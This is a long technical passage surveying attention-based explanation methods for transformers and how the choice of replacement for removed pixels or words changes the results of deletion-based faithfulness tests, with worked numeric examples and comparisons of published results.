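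The disagreement is also partly about standards. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that if an explanation need only be a plausible account of a decision, it doesn't matter that other accounts exist. They accept that it does matter to someone who wants the one faithful account. People who want faithfulness also differ in how much error they tolerate. Tutek and Šnajder contrast Cynthia Rudin, who holds that a small share of false explanations is enough to make the rest untrustworthy, with Zachary Lipton, who would still trust a model whose mistakes people would also make. Attention in these models has already failed Rudin's standard, but whether it meets a laxer one depends on the dataset and on how much the encoder mixes information across words.

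## Attention in transformers: from many heads to one score

The recurrent classifiers that Jain and Wallace studied had one attention layer, which gave each word one weight. A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models and many image classifiers, applies attention in every layer, several times in parallel and at every position, so a word or image patch has no single attention weight. To get one score for each, a user has to combine thousands or even millions of weights. Several methods do this, but their heatmaps differ in how faithful they are, and experiments comparing them do not all agree.

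### Why a transformer has no single weight per input

In each layer, every position $i$ computes a share $\alpha_{ij}$ for every position $j$ that it can see. (In a language model that generates text, a token sees only itself and earlier tokens.) These shares form a square matrix $A$ with one row for each receiving position, and each row adds up to 1. A layer has several heads, which do this side by side with different learned parameters. Leaving out some rescaling, the new vector at position $i$ is

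$$x_i + \sum_h \sum_j \alpha^h_{ij}\, v^h_j$$

where $x_i$ is the old vector and $v^h_j$ is the value vector that head $h$ makes from position $j$. A small feed-forward network then transforms each position separately, and the next layer starts from the result.

Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, trained a small vision transformer with 12 layers and 3 heads per layer on images cut into 256 patches. Like most vision transformers, it has one extra position, the class token, whose final vector goes to the classifier. Each head therefore has 257 × 257 = 66,049 attention weights per image, and the 36 heads together have almost 2.4 million.

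A simple shortcut is to average the class token's row of the last layer's attention matrix over the heads. This gives one number per patch, but it leaves out most of the network's computation.

Heads differ in what they attend to. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) shows three heads of the language model Phi-3.5-mini as it answers a question about the shortest field goal in an American football match. One head in layer 19 puts large weights on "27", "21" and "25", the three distances in the answer. The other two attend to seemingly unrelated parts of the match report. Averaging over heads mixes all three patterns.

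The term $x_i$ in the formula is the residual connection, which carries a position's own vector forward regardless of the attention weights. If the heads add only a short vector to a long $x_i$, the layer hardly changes that position, even though each head's weights still add up to 1.

Value vectors also vary in length, so a large weight can have a small effect. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi et al., 2020) found that this happens systematically in BERT, an early transformer for text. BERT's heads give large weights to punctuation and to the special tokens that mark where a text ends, but these tokens have such short value vectors that they contribute little. One reason is probably the softmax, which makes a head's weights add up to 1 even if the text contains nothing the head responds to. The head can then put its weight on tokens with short value vectors, which barely changes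 its output.

Such tokens can dominate an averaged heatmap. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah et al., 2026) reports that the averaged attention of mBART, a multilingual model, concentrates on the last token of the source sentence almost regardless of which word the model is translating.

Finally, each layer mixes information across positions, as the BiLSTM did, so a last-layer weight on a position applies to information from other words as well as the word at that position.

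### Following attention through the layers

**Attention rollout**, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), deals with the last of these problems. It averages the heads in each layer, mixes the result half and half with the identity matrix $I$ to stand for the residual connection, and multiplies the layers together:

$$\hat A^{(\ell)} = \tfrac12 \bar A^{(\ell)} + \tfrac12 I, \qquad R = \hat A^{(L)} \cdots \hat A^{(2)} \hat A^{(1)}$$

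where $\bar A^{(\ell)}$ is the head-averaged matrix of layer $\ell$ and $L$ is the number of layers. The class token's row of $R$ is the heatmap.

The example model has two layers and three positions: the class token, "dull" and "film". The table gives invented weights averaged over heads, with the mixed values in the last three columns.

| Receiving position | to class | to "dull" | to "film" | mixed: class | mixed: "dull" | mixed: "film" |
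|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, class | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Layer 1, "dull" | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Layer 1, "film" | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Layer 2, class | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In layer 2 the class token gives "film" three times as much attention as "dull". Rollout asks where the vectors in layer 2 came from. There are three routes from the class token in layer 2 back to the word "dull", one through each position in layer 1. The mixed weights along each route multiply, and the routes add up:

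$$0.6 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.18 + 0.09 + 0.12 = 0.39$$

For "film" the sum is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.25, and for the class token itself it is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. So rollout ranks "dull" above "film", reversing their order in the last layer. This happens because the position of "film" already contained a lot of information from "dull", and the class token had attended to "dull" directly in layer 1.

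**Attention flow**, from the same paper, treats the same mixed weights as the capacities of pipes. A word's score is the most water that could flow between the class token at the top and that word at the bottom, using all the pipes. With two layers, each route carries as much as its narrower pipe allows. For "dull" that is 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.7, for "film" 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.5, and for the class token 0.6. The three rank in the same order as in rollout here, but their scores are closer together and do not add up to 1. Solving a flow problem for every input is also much slower than multiplying matrices, and most later comparisons use rollout.

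Both methods treat attention weights as if they were the amounts of information passed on. They ignore the value vectors and the feed-forward networks, and assume every layer keeps exactly half of a position's old vector. They also give the same heatmap for every class, so if a photograph contains an elephant and a zebra, rollout cannot produce a separate map for each.

### Vector lengths, gradients and ablation inside a layer

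Kobayashi and colleagues replace the weight with the length of what actually gets added to position $i$:

$$s_{ij} = \Big\lVert \sum_h \alpha^h_{ij}\, v^h_j \Big\rVert$$

Suppose the example's second layer has one head, with value vectors of length 1 for the class token, 4 for "dull" and 0.5 for "film". Multiplying the attention weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 by these lengths gives scores of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.3, which puts "dull" well ahead. This correction removes most of the false importance of punctuation and special tokens, but it covers only one layer and doesn't account for the vectors' directions. A long vector can point in a direction that doesn't affect the classifier's output, or two long vectors can cancel each other out.

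A way to bring in the classifier is to weight attention by gradients. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, compute for each layer

$$\bar A^{(\ell)} = I + \frac1H \sum_h \Big( \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial A_h^{(\ell)}} \odot R_h^{(\ell)} \Big)^{+}$$

and then multiply the layers together, as in rollout. $H$ is the number of heads, $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, and the plus sign sets negative values to zero. The gradient measures how much the score $f_c$ of class $c$ would change if a particular attention weight grew slightly. $R_h^{(\ell)}$ comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, a procedure that starts with the class score and divides it up backwards through the network, one layer at a time. Simpler versions put the attention weights themselves in place of $R$. One of these is **gradient attention rollout**.

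The gradient makes the scores class-specific. In the simpler version, if a head gives "dull" a weight of 0.2 and "film" a weight of 0.6, and the gradients for the class "negative" are 2 and 0.1, the products are 0.4 and 0.06. For the class "positive", the gradient at "dull" might be −2, and the method would set that product to zero. A head that has no effect on the chosen class contributes nothing to the average, which plain rollout cannot ensure. As usual with gradients, they measure the effect of a tiny change, which may be a poor guide to the effect of a complete removal.

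**Value zeroing**, from *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* by Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), takes the removal literally but does it inside the network. It sets the value vector of position $j$ to zero, leaves all the attention weights as they were, and recomputes the layer's output at position $i$. With $\tilde x_i$ for the original output and $\tilde x_i^{\neg j}$ for the new one, the score is

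$$C_{ij} = 1 - \cos\big(\tilde x_i^{\neg j},\, \tilde x_i\big)$$

If the original output is (3, 4) and the new one is (3, 0), the cosine is 9 / (3 × 5) = 0.6 and the score is 0.4. The score accounts for the residual connection and the feed-forward network, since both are part of the recomputation. The input text stays intact, so the model never processes a sentence with missing words. But the score measures a change in a hidden vector, not in the model's output. Like the vector lengths, it has to be combined across layers, and it is the same for every class.

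| Score | What it adds to the raw weights | Class-specific? |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | Paths through all layers, with a fixed half for the residual connection | No |
| Attention flow | The same paths, limited by their narrowest link | No |
| Value-vector length | How much each position actually contributes | No |
| Gradient-weighted attention | The effect of each weight on a chosen class | Yes |
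| Value zeroing | The whole layer's response to losing one position | No |

### Vision transformers: three comparisons that seem to conflict

The strongest result for rollout comes from Jia and colleagues' work on factory inspection. Their images are 64-by-64-pixel maps of silicon wafers showing which chips passed or failed a test, and the classifier has to recognise nine patterns of failure, including "none". They trained four kinds of network from scratch. They applied attention rollout to the small vision transformer and Grad-CAM, which weights a network's internal maps by their gradients, to the other three. Those were two convolutional networks and Swin, a transformer that attends only within small windows and shrinks its map of the image in stages.

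Jia and colleagues then deleted pixels in order of importance by setting them to 0. Rollout's area under the deletion curve, where lower is better, was 0.211, and the three Grad-CAM pairings scored 0.432 to 0.525. These are averages over 594 test images and three training runs per network. Comparing areas between networks can mislead because networks lose confidence at different rates, but the random control provides a baseline for each network. In one training run, rollout scored 0.221 on the vision transformer, against 0.480 for a random order. Grad-CAM scored 0.486 and 0.544 on the two convolutional networks, against 0.498 and 0.508 for a random order, so it identified the pixels those networks used little or no better than chance.

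Jia and colleagues also ran Grad-CAM on the vision transformer itself, and it scored 0.492, again no better than random. The last layer's attention alone scored 0.367. So on these images, somewhat less than half of rollout's advantage comes from using attention at all, and the rest comes from tracing it through the layers.

There are two reasons not to generalize this result to Grad-CAM as a whole. First, a Grad-CAM heatmap can be no finer than the layer it is computed from, and on a 64-pixel image Swin's last layer has only a 2 by 2 map, which is too coarse to pick out a scratch. Second, the convolutional networks' heatmaps were also coarse blobs, and they sat in nearly the same corner whatever the wafer looked like.

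The other reason is that the vision transformer's Grad-CAM map is blank in the example that Jia and colleagues show, and a blank map ranks pixels arbitrarily. This can happen when only the class token goes to the classifier. The patch vectors that leave the last layer then have no effect on the output, so their gradients are 0. Grad-CAM gives a blank map there, but one layer earlier it may give a usable one. Jia and colleagues did check for zero gradients in the convolutional networks. A score equal to random may therefore be due as much to where Grad-CAM was applied as to what it can do.

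Their result also depended on what replaced the deleted pixels. When they used a blurred version of the image, rollout's score rose from 0.221 to 0.693, worse than two of the three Grad-CAM pairings (0.559 and 0.681) and about level with the third (0.700). They suggest that blurring a compact cluster of failed chips leaves enough of it for the classifier to recognise. Rollout also lost its advantage on a second dataset, MVTec AD, which has colour photographs of products to be classified as good or defective. There the networks were pretrained on ImageNet, and rollout had the worst deletion score of the four pairings, 0.770, while Grad-CAM scored between 0.413 and 0.671. This test used one training run and 200 images, and the vision transformer was also the least accurate of the four networks, so the cause is unclear.

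Barekatain and Glocker (2025), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging*, reached the opposite conclusion about Grad-CAM. They fine-tuned four pretrained transformers on photographs of blood cells and on breast ultrasound images, and compared Grad-CAM with gradient attention rollout. Their text reports that Grad-CAM was better on every network. The averages in their own tables are less one-sided:

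| Deletion area (lower is better) | ViT | DeiT | DINO | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells, Grad-CAM | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| Blood cells, gradient rollout | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Ultrasound, Grad-CAM | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Ultrasound, gradient rollout | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

ViT is the standard design, DeiT is a version that needs less training data, and DINO is one pretrained without labels. Gradient rollout scores best on deletion for ViT and Swin on both datasets, and Grad-CAM scores best for DeiT and DINO. Grad-CAM has a clearer lead on insertion, where it wins six of the eight comparisons, ties one and loses one. The tables do support the claim that Grad-CAM with DINO is the best pairing overall. However, they contain no random control, so a deletion area of 0.82 for Grad-CAM on Swin could be worse than chance or could just mean that Swin stays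 confident whatever one deletes. It is also unclear what a rollout score for Swin represents. Jia and colleagues declined to compute one because Swin has no class token and its windows do not connect every patch to every other.

On ordinary photographs, plain rollout did worse than its class-specific successors. In *What Helps—and What Hurts*, Su and Luo (2026) removed the 196 patches of an ImageNet picture one at a time by setting them to 0, once starting from the most important patch and once from the least important. They scored each method by the difference between the areas under the two curves. A random order would score about 0, since the two directions would be alike on average, so the measure has a built-in random control.

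| Difference in area (higher is better) | Rollout | Relevance propagation (Chefer et al.) | AG-CAM | BiCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, one main object | 0.269 | 0.340 | 0.369 | 0.382 |
| VOC, scenes with two classes | 0.148 | 0.403 | 0.427 | 0.463 |
| COCO, scenes with two classes | 0.181 | 0.398 | 0.414 | 0.441 |

AG-CAM and BiCAM both weight attention by gradients. BiCAM is Su and Luo's own method, so its narrow lead over AG-CAM deserves some caution, and on ImageNet AG-CAM was slightly better at finding the most important patches. Su and Luo had less of a stake in how the two older methods, rollout and relevance propagation, ranked. On ImageNet, rollout is clearly better than chance and not far behind relevance propagation. When a scene contains objects of two classes, rollout scores less than half as high as relevance propagation, as one would expect from a map that does not distinguish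 between classes. This is the best evidence in these three papers that being class-specific matters for faithfulness.

The three papers did not run the same contest:

| | Jia and colleagues | Barekatain and Glocker | Su and Luo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention score | Plain rollout | Gradient attention rollout | Plain rollout |
| Main rival | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM | Relevance propagation with gradients |
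| Model | Small, trained from scratch | Pretrained, then fine-tuned | ViT-B/16, a larger standard model |
| Images | Wafer maps, 64 × 64 pixels | Blood cells and ultrasound, 224 × 224 | Photographs, 224 × 224 |
| Removal | Pixels set to 0, the value of the background | Pixels "masked" | Whole patches set to 0 |
| Random control | Yes | No | Built into the measure |

This explains much of the conflict. Jia and colleagues' wafers mostly show one pattern on an empty background, so a map that ignores the class loses little, and setting a chip to the background value is a fairly natural way to remove it. Rollout can do well there and still do worse than relevance propagation on photographs with several objects. The disagreement over Grad-CAM remains. It failed on small networks trained from scratch with very coarse final maps, but did reasonably well on pretrained networks at a higher resolution.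 No experiment here varies the training, resolution and layer separately, so it is unclear which is responsible. The sensible default for explaining a vision transformer is a class-specific score, checked against a random removal order on the same model, using a fill for the removed regions that suits the images.

A heatmap can cover the object well and still be unfaithful, so measuring overlap cannot replace testing faithfulness. On ImageNet, rollout overlapped with the labelled objects better than relevance propagation did (0.360 against 0.203 on a scale from 0 to 1) but was less faithful. On the photographs of defective products, rollout had the best overlap with the marked defects and the worst deletion score.

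### Language models: does the average over heads mean anything?

Averaging attention over all heads and layers remains common for language models because it is easy. Its accuracy seems to depend on the model. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe earlier work in which average attention identified the parts of a text that some models had used almost as accurately as direct ablation did, but was very inaccurate for other models.

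Nourbakhsh and colleagues got a favourable result when they tested whether attribution maps help another model learn. From a trained translation model, the teacher, they computed a map of how much each source token mattered to each target token. They then trained a smaller or similar model, the student, from scratch while feeding the map into the attention scores of its encoder, the part that reads the source sentence. They reasoned that a map that captures how the teacher translates should help the student translate. The table gives BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a reference translation, when the student multiplies its attention scores by the map.

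| Teacher and language pair | No map | Average attention | Value zeroing | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marian-MT, German–English | 25.8 | 45.8 | 45.8 | 35.4 |
| Marian-MT, French–English | 27.0 | 55.8 | 54.1 | 40.1 |
| Marian-MT, Arabic–English | 40.7 | 66.4 | 68.7 | 54.2 |
| mBART, German–English | 26.1 | 39.0 | 51.4 | 28.8 |
| mBART, French–English | 27.1 | 59.7 | 63.0 | 37.5 |
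| mBART, Arabic–English | 40.7 | 73.4 | 74.4 | 53.5 |

Attention ranks first on its own only for French with Marian-MT, a family of models that each translate a single language pair. It ties with value zeroing for German, and value zeroing ranks first everywhere else. Both do far better than the gradient methods. With mBART, whose attention concentrates on the last source token, the result also depended on how the student used the map. For German, the student did slightly worse with the attention map than with no map (24.2 to 25.0), whether the map was added to its scores, averaged with them or used to replace them. Value zeroing helped in every case.

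The gains are far too large to come from better translation skill. Nourbakhsh and colleagues computed these maps from the reference translation and gave them to the student during testing too, so each map contains hints about the answer. They acknowledge that this setting is idealised and treat the scores as a ranking of methods. The ranking may still favour attention for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. The student takes in the maps through its own attention, so maps that already look like attention should be easier for it to use. In a related result, Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained another transformer to reproduce the maps, and the maps it reproduced best were the ones that helped students most.

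The comparison with gradients is also slightly uneven, because most gradient scores came from the first layer, while attention was averaged over all layers. The one gradient method that used the encoder's last layer beat the other gradient methods in all six settings. Most of the maps hurt the student's performance when they were added to cross-attention, where target positions attend to the source. The experiment shows that averaged attention contains usable information about which words correspond, but not whether the teacher relied on those words in proportion to their weights.

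A more direct approach is to change a head's attention and see what happens to the output. In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) did this for words whose translation depends on an earlier sentence. The German translation of "it", for example, depends on the gender of the noun that "it" refers to. They distinguish whether a head attends to the noun, whether accuracy depends on that attention (it falls when they lower the attention to 0.01), and whether more attention would help (accuracy rises when they raise the attention to 0.99).

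Maka and colleagues studied 50 such phenomena in four language models and found that the average attention a head gives to the relevant word need not be related to the model's performance. They think the models have learned redundant heads, so several can provide the same information. This is a serious problem for a heatmap that averages across heads, because it gives heads that make no difference the same weight as heads that do.

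Their intervention shares a limit with the swapped weights of Jain and Wallace, because the head might never produce an attention weight of 0.99 itself. An improvement shows what the head could contribute, which may not be what it contributed to a given translation. Maka and colleagues also used gradients to predict which heads would help when pushed, and scored the predictions by average precision, which is 1 if every helpful head ranks above every unhelpful one. The gradient of a loss that compared the correct word with wrong alternatives scored between 0.45 and 0.68. The gradient of the correct word's log-probability alone scored 0.04 or less in six of the seven settings. The choice of which output to differentiate therefore matters a great deal for gradient-weighted attention, and even the better choice is only a rough guide to the effect of a large change.

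### Learning how much to trust each head

If heads differ in how much they matter, one can try to learn a weight for each. This is the idea behind AT2, short for Attribution with Attention, from Cohen-Wang and colleagues. They want to know which sources, meaning tokens or sentences of a given text, led a language model to write a particular answer. For a source $s$, let $a_{\ell h}(s)$ be the total attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to its tokens, averaged over the tokens of the answer. The score is

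$$\phi(s) = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h}(s)$$

with one coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ per head, the same for every text. Ordinary average attention is the special case in which all the coefficients are equal.

An invented example shows how averaging heads and weighting them can rank sentences differently. Head A puts 0.7 of its attention on sentence 1 and 0.1 on sentence 2, while head B puts 0.1 on sentence 1 and 0.8 on sentence 2. The averages are 0.40 for sentence 1 and 0.45 for sentence 2, so sentence 2 ranks higher. In a weighted sum with coefficients of 2 for head A and 0.1 for head B, the scores are 1.41 and 0.28, so sentence 1 ranks higher.

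Cohen-Wang and colleagues learn the coefficients from ablation:

1. Take 2,000 texts with questions and let the model answer each one, recording its attention weights.
2. For each text, remove a random half or so of the sources by blocking all attention to them, and record how probable the original answer still is. Do this 32 times per text.
3. For each removal, add up the scores of the sources that are left. Adjust the coefficients until these sums correlate as closely as possible with the log-odds of the answer.

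To explain a new answer, one only has to form the weighted sum.

Training AT2 takes about 64,000 runs of the model and is done once per model. The alternative is to run ablations for each new text and fit a separate linear model to the results, which takes at least 32 runs per text for similar quality. At 32 runs per text, the alternative has used as many runs as the training after 2,000 texts, or after fewer texts if each one gets more ablations. Once trained, AT2 takes less than half the time of a single run, even when it has to recompute the attention weights because the software did not store them. It is also over eight times as fast as the backward pass that a gradient needs.

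Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, using summaries and questions about documents, and on a version of DeepSeek-R1, whose answers they traced back to its own intermediate reasoning. Using 400 examples from each dataset, they measured how much the answer's log-probability fell after they removed the five top-scored sources, and how well the scores predicted the effects of random removals. AT2 beat average attention and gradients on both measures and roughly matched the separate linear models, even for Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention was poor. Coefficients learned from a general collection of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself, which suggests that the useful heads depend largely on the model rather than the task.

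This is good evidence that a language model's attention weights contain the information needed for a faithful score, and that averaging the heads equally wastes it. But AT2 is trained to predict the effects of blocking sources, and the tests then measure the effects of removing sources. Integrated gradients and rollout have no such training. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge this by claiming only that the scores are faithful to what ablation does. If blocking half of a document puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, AT2 will learn to predict the model's behaviour in that state.

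The score is also a sum, so it cannot represent redundancy. If two sentences each suffice for the answer, each still gets a share of the total. Because training rewards only correlation, a score of 0.8 does not correspond to any particular fall in probability.

AT2 also improved answers on HotpotQA, a result that doesn't depend on this kind of test. Each HotpotQA question requires two passages out of several, most of which are distractors. The model answered better when given only the passages AT2 scored highest than when given the full text. Selecting passages with AT2 also worked better than selecting them by average attention or by a linear model fitted to 32 ablations.

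### Reading the source from a single head

Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025), in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, went further and used one head. To find it, they wrote 1,000 short passages with an altered fact, such as that the Space Needle is in New York. A model that answers "New York" must have taken it from the passage, since its training would have taught it "Seattle". They then ran the model on an unrelated passage and copied the output of individual heads from that run into the original one. If the probability of "New York" dropped sharply, the head had been carrying the answer. Replacing about ten heads brought the average probability of the answer below 5%.

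From these heads, Basu and colleagues picked the one whose attention was most concentrated, which in Vicuna-7B is head 30 in layer 18. As the model writes an answer, their method finds the sentence this head attends to most for each answer token and reports the top few sentences as the source, without an extra run of the model. On several question-answering datasets, it located the answer more often than gradients, sentence similarity or asking the model to name its source.

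Most of these tests check whether the chosen sentence is the one known to contain the answer. This helps users check a claim against a document, but it doesn't test faithfulness, because a model can produce the answer without using that sentence. Basu and colleagues also ran a removal test for longer answers, on 1,000 examples from each of two datasets. Deleting the top-ranked sentences changed the answer's log-probability more than deleting the sentences the other methods chose.

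Basu and colleagues' own experiments show where the single head fails. In a second set of passages, they replaced the answer with something meaningless, such as a dash, so that the model answered from memory instead of from the passage. The head still attended strongly to the dash. They made use of this by increasing the attention to that spot in the most important layers, after which the model gave the answer in the passage for 92% of the questions. But anyone using the head's attention as an explanation would have cited the sentence "the Space Needle is located in –" as the source of the answer "Seattle". Removing that sentence should expose the error, because the model would presumably still answer "Seattle" without it.

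## What is put in place of a removed pixel or word

Most networks need a complete input, so a removed pixel or word has to be replaced with something. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) defines the deletion curve with "a placeholder value" in each removed position, which allows almost any replacement. In Jia and colleagues' tests on wafer maps, attention rollout looked far more faithful than Grad-CAM when deleted pixels were set to 0, but no better when they were filled in from a blurred copy of the image, even though the heatmaps and networks were the same.

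### The options and their side effects

| Replacement | What it removes | What it adds or leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Image: black | Colour and texture, unless the region was already dark | Hard edges and black shapes |
| Image: average colour | The same, unless the region was close to the average | Flat patches with edges |
| Image: blur | Fine detail | Leaves rough shapes and colours |
| Image: random noise | Nearly everything in the region | A grainy texture that photographs lack |
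| Image: inpainting (filling in from the surroundings) | The region's own pixels | New content, which may contain the same evidence |
| Text: deletion | The word and its place | Broken grammar, and later words move up |
| Text: a mask token | The word, but not its place | A token the classifier may rarely have met |
| Text: a vector of zeros | The word's vector | A vector that belongs to no word |
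| Text: a random word | The word | A new and possibly misleading meaning |
| Either: masking inside the attention computation | The patch or token altogether | Fewer inputs than the model is used to |

Even "zero" is ambiguous for images. Many pipelines subtract the average colour before the image reaches the network, so a pixel set to 0 after that step has the average colour, not black.

A more natural fill does not remove every artefact. The review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) fills removed pixels by simple inpainting to avoid visual artefacts. Of the methods compared, integrated gradients still made the network's output fall by far the fastest at first, but the fall then stalled. The review connects this pattern with adversarial examples, which are small changes that fool a network without removing much evidence.

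The pattern of removed pixels also matters. Removing pixels in random order leaves many isolated pixels, while following a heatmap usually removes whole regions. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) finds that this isolation contributes to the drop in the class score, alongside the loss of information. A random control can therefore lower the score by making the image look strange, and a decent heatmap may look no better than chance.

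### A linear model already gives conflicting verdicts

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, show that the choice of replacement favours some attribution methods over others even in a linear model, where nothing about the network is mysterious. The class score is

$$f(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$$

and putting $r_i$ in place of $x_i$ changes it by $w_i(r_i - x_i)$. With $r_i = 0$ the change is $-w_i x_i$, so the quickest way to lower the score is to remove the elements with the largest $w_i x_i$ first. That is exactly the order that input times gradient gives. Other replacements have other best orders.

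The table lists three pixels with invented weights and brightness values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Its last three columns show how much the class score changes, on average, when the tester alters each pixel.

| Pixel | Weight | Brightness | Set to black (0) | Set to mid-grey (0.5) | Noise from 0 to 1 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.3 | −1.2 | +0.8 | +2.0 |
| B | 1 | 0.9 | −0.9 | −0.4 | +0.5 |
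| C | 2 | 0.8 | −1.6 | −0.6 | +1.0 |

If removed pixels are replaced with black, the best order for the deletion test is C, A, B. If they are replaced with grey, the best order is C, B, A, because A is a dark pixel with a positive weight, so brightening it raises the class score. The plain gradient ranks the pixels A, C, B, which is not the best order in either case.

Added noise, by contrast, averages 0.5, so it changes the score by $w_i/2$ on average. Adding positive noise to a pixel with a positive weight raises the score, and starting with the largest weight raises it fastest. Deletion rewards a low score, so the best order here is B, C, A, the reverse of the gradient's. If the noise averaged zero, all orders would tie. Picard and colleagues conclude that the plain gradient is the best possible method, but their proof gets the direction wrong. They are right that the change in score doesn't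 depend on the pixel's value.

Their theory adds noise to the pixel's value, while their experiments replace that value with noise. In a linear model, replacing it with noise between 0 and 1 has the same average effect as replacing it with mid-grey, so the effect again depends on the pixel's original value.

In a linear model, leave-one-out with replacement $r$ and integrated gradients with reference $r$ both give $w_i(x_i - r_i)$, which is the best possible ranking for a deletion test that uses the same $r$. This suggests that a method has an advantage whenever it shares its replacement value with the test. Each ranking is correct for its own question, such as what would happen if this pixel were black. That question is sensible for a wafer map, where 0 is the real background value, but its usefulness is less clear for a photograph of a beach.

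### Eleven replacements on ImageNet

Deep networks are not linear, so Picard and colleagues also ran the test on ResNet50, a standard convolutional network, with ImageNet photographs. They used eleven replacements: zero, a random colour, two kinds of noise, the average and the median colour of the dataset, the average colour of the image itself, pixels shuffled across the image or within a neighbourhood, and two that scramble the image's frequencies. Across 14,000 heatmaps, the deletion ranking of the attribution methods changed greatly from one replacement to another, so a tester could often make a particular method rank first by choosing the replacement.

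Insertion, which here starts from a fully replaced image, gave much steadier rankings. To find out why, Picard and colleagues measured how unusual each altered image was by its distance from the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. On average, about 80% of the insertion score came from steps where the image was out-of-distribution, whereas about 80% of the deletion score came from steps where it was in-distribution. They argue that insertion mostly rewards heatmaps that quickly bring the image back in-distribution, whichever replacement was used. *Making Sense of Dependence* preferred deletion because it stays close to the real image. This result supports that preference, but it does not support deletion's rankings.

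On a vision transformer, with nine replacements and 6,000 heatmaps, deletion was as unstable as before and insertion was less steady than on ResNet50.

Picard and colleagues want a replacement that removes information and keeps the image in-distribution. They measured removal by how far the network's class scores shrank overall, and found that the ordinary replacements that removed more information also made the images more unusual. Some did not remove all the information, since ResNet50 confidently assigned classes to images that contained only the replacement.

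Filling the gap with a generative inpainting model makes the result resemble a photograph, but the model can put back the evidence that was removed. Suppose a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them. Deletion removes the snow first, and the inpainting model, working from the rest of the picture, paints more snow. The class score doesn't fall, so a correct heatmap gets a poor score. In another example, a scattered mask and a structured one led to nearly the same reconstruction, so the two heatmaps would have received the same deletion score.

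They compute their own fill for each network by optimising an image until the layer just before the class scores outputs zeros, then using pieces of that image. This fill does better on the trade-off than the eleven others. That is encouraging but not surprising, because zeros in that layer give the class scores almost no input, which is close to how they measure removal. The result doesn't establish that rankings made with this fill are more accurate. They acknowledge that the optimisation may not find the best such image.

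### Removing from both ends

A simpler remedy is to keep the replacement and change the removal order. In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) start from the same complaint, that testers replace removed pixels with everything from average colours to inpainting and that the choice affects the result. Their measure, the symmetric relevance gain, is the area under the curve when the least important pixels are removed first, minus the area when the most important are removed first. Su and Luo used the same kind of difference for vision transformers.

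The subtraction cancels any damage that depends only on how many pixels are removed. If black patches lower the network's probability by 0.2 after ten removals, regardless of which patches are removed, both curves fall by 0.2 and the difference between them stays the same. The subtraction cannot cancel damage that depends on which pixels the tester altered, so in the three-pixel example the best order for the combined score is still C, A, B with black and C, B, A with grey.

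Picard and colleagues tried the combined measure on ResNet50 with twelve attribution methods and ten replacements, and the rankings still depended on the replacement. They accept that Blücher and colleagues found more stable rankings in tests of six methods, but attribute this to the use of mild replacements, which keep images fairly natural and remove less information. The two results are compatible. Running the test from both ends improves it with little extra work, and helps most when the replacements being compared are already similar.

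### When the holes decide the label

The replacement for a removed pixel or word often pushes a model towards particular labels, which Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) call missingness bias in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. (This is Saachi Jain, not the Jain of *Attention is not Explanation*.) When they blacked out a random half of the 16-by-16-pixel squares in ImageNet photographs, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "carton" and "crossword puzzle", which a picture with black squares looks a little like. The network mislabelled one photograph of a flatworm whether the missing squares were the most important, the least important or random ones.

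A vision transformer allows a different kind of removal from a convolutional network. A convolutional network slides its filters over an unbroken grid, so it cannot skip a region. A vision transformer takes a set of patches, each with a marker for its position, so the tester can leave some out. With half the patches gone, the transformer's predictions stayed spread over the classes roughly as before. For the flatworm image, it predicted "flatworm" or "sea slug". Further training on images with half the patches missing barely changed its behavior, which suggests that it could already handle missing patches.

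LIME computes its scores by hiding regions of the image, so the fill colour affects the heatmap. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight different fill colours and compared the top-ranked regions for every pair of colours. On ResNet-50, the heatmaps for two colours agreed hardly more than random ones would.

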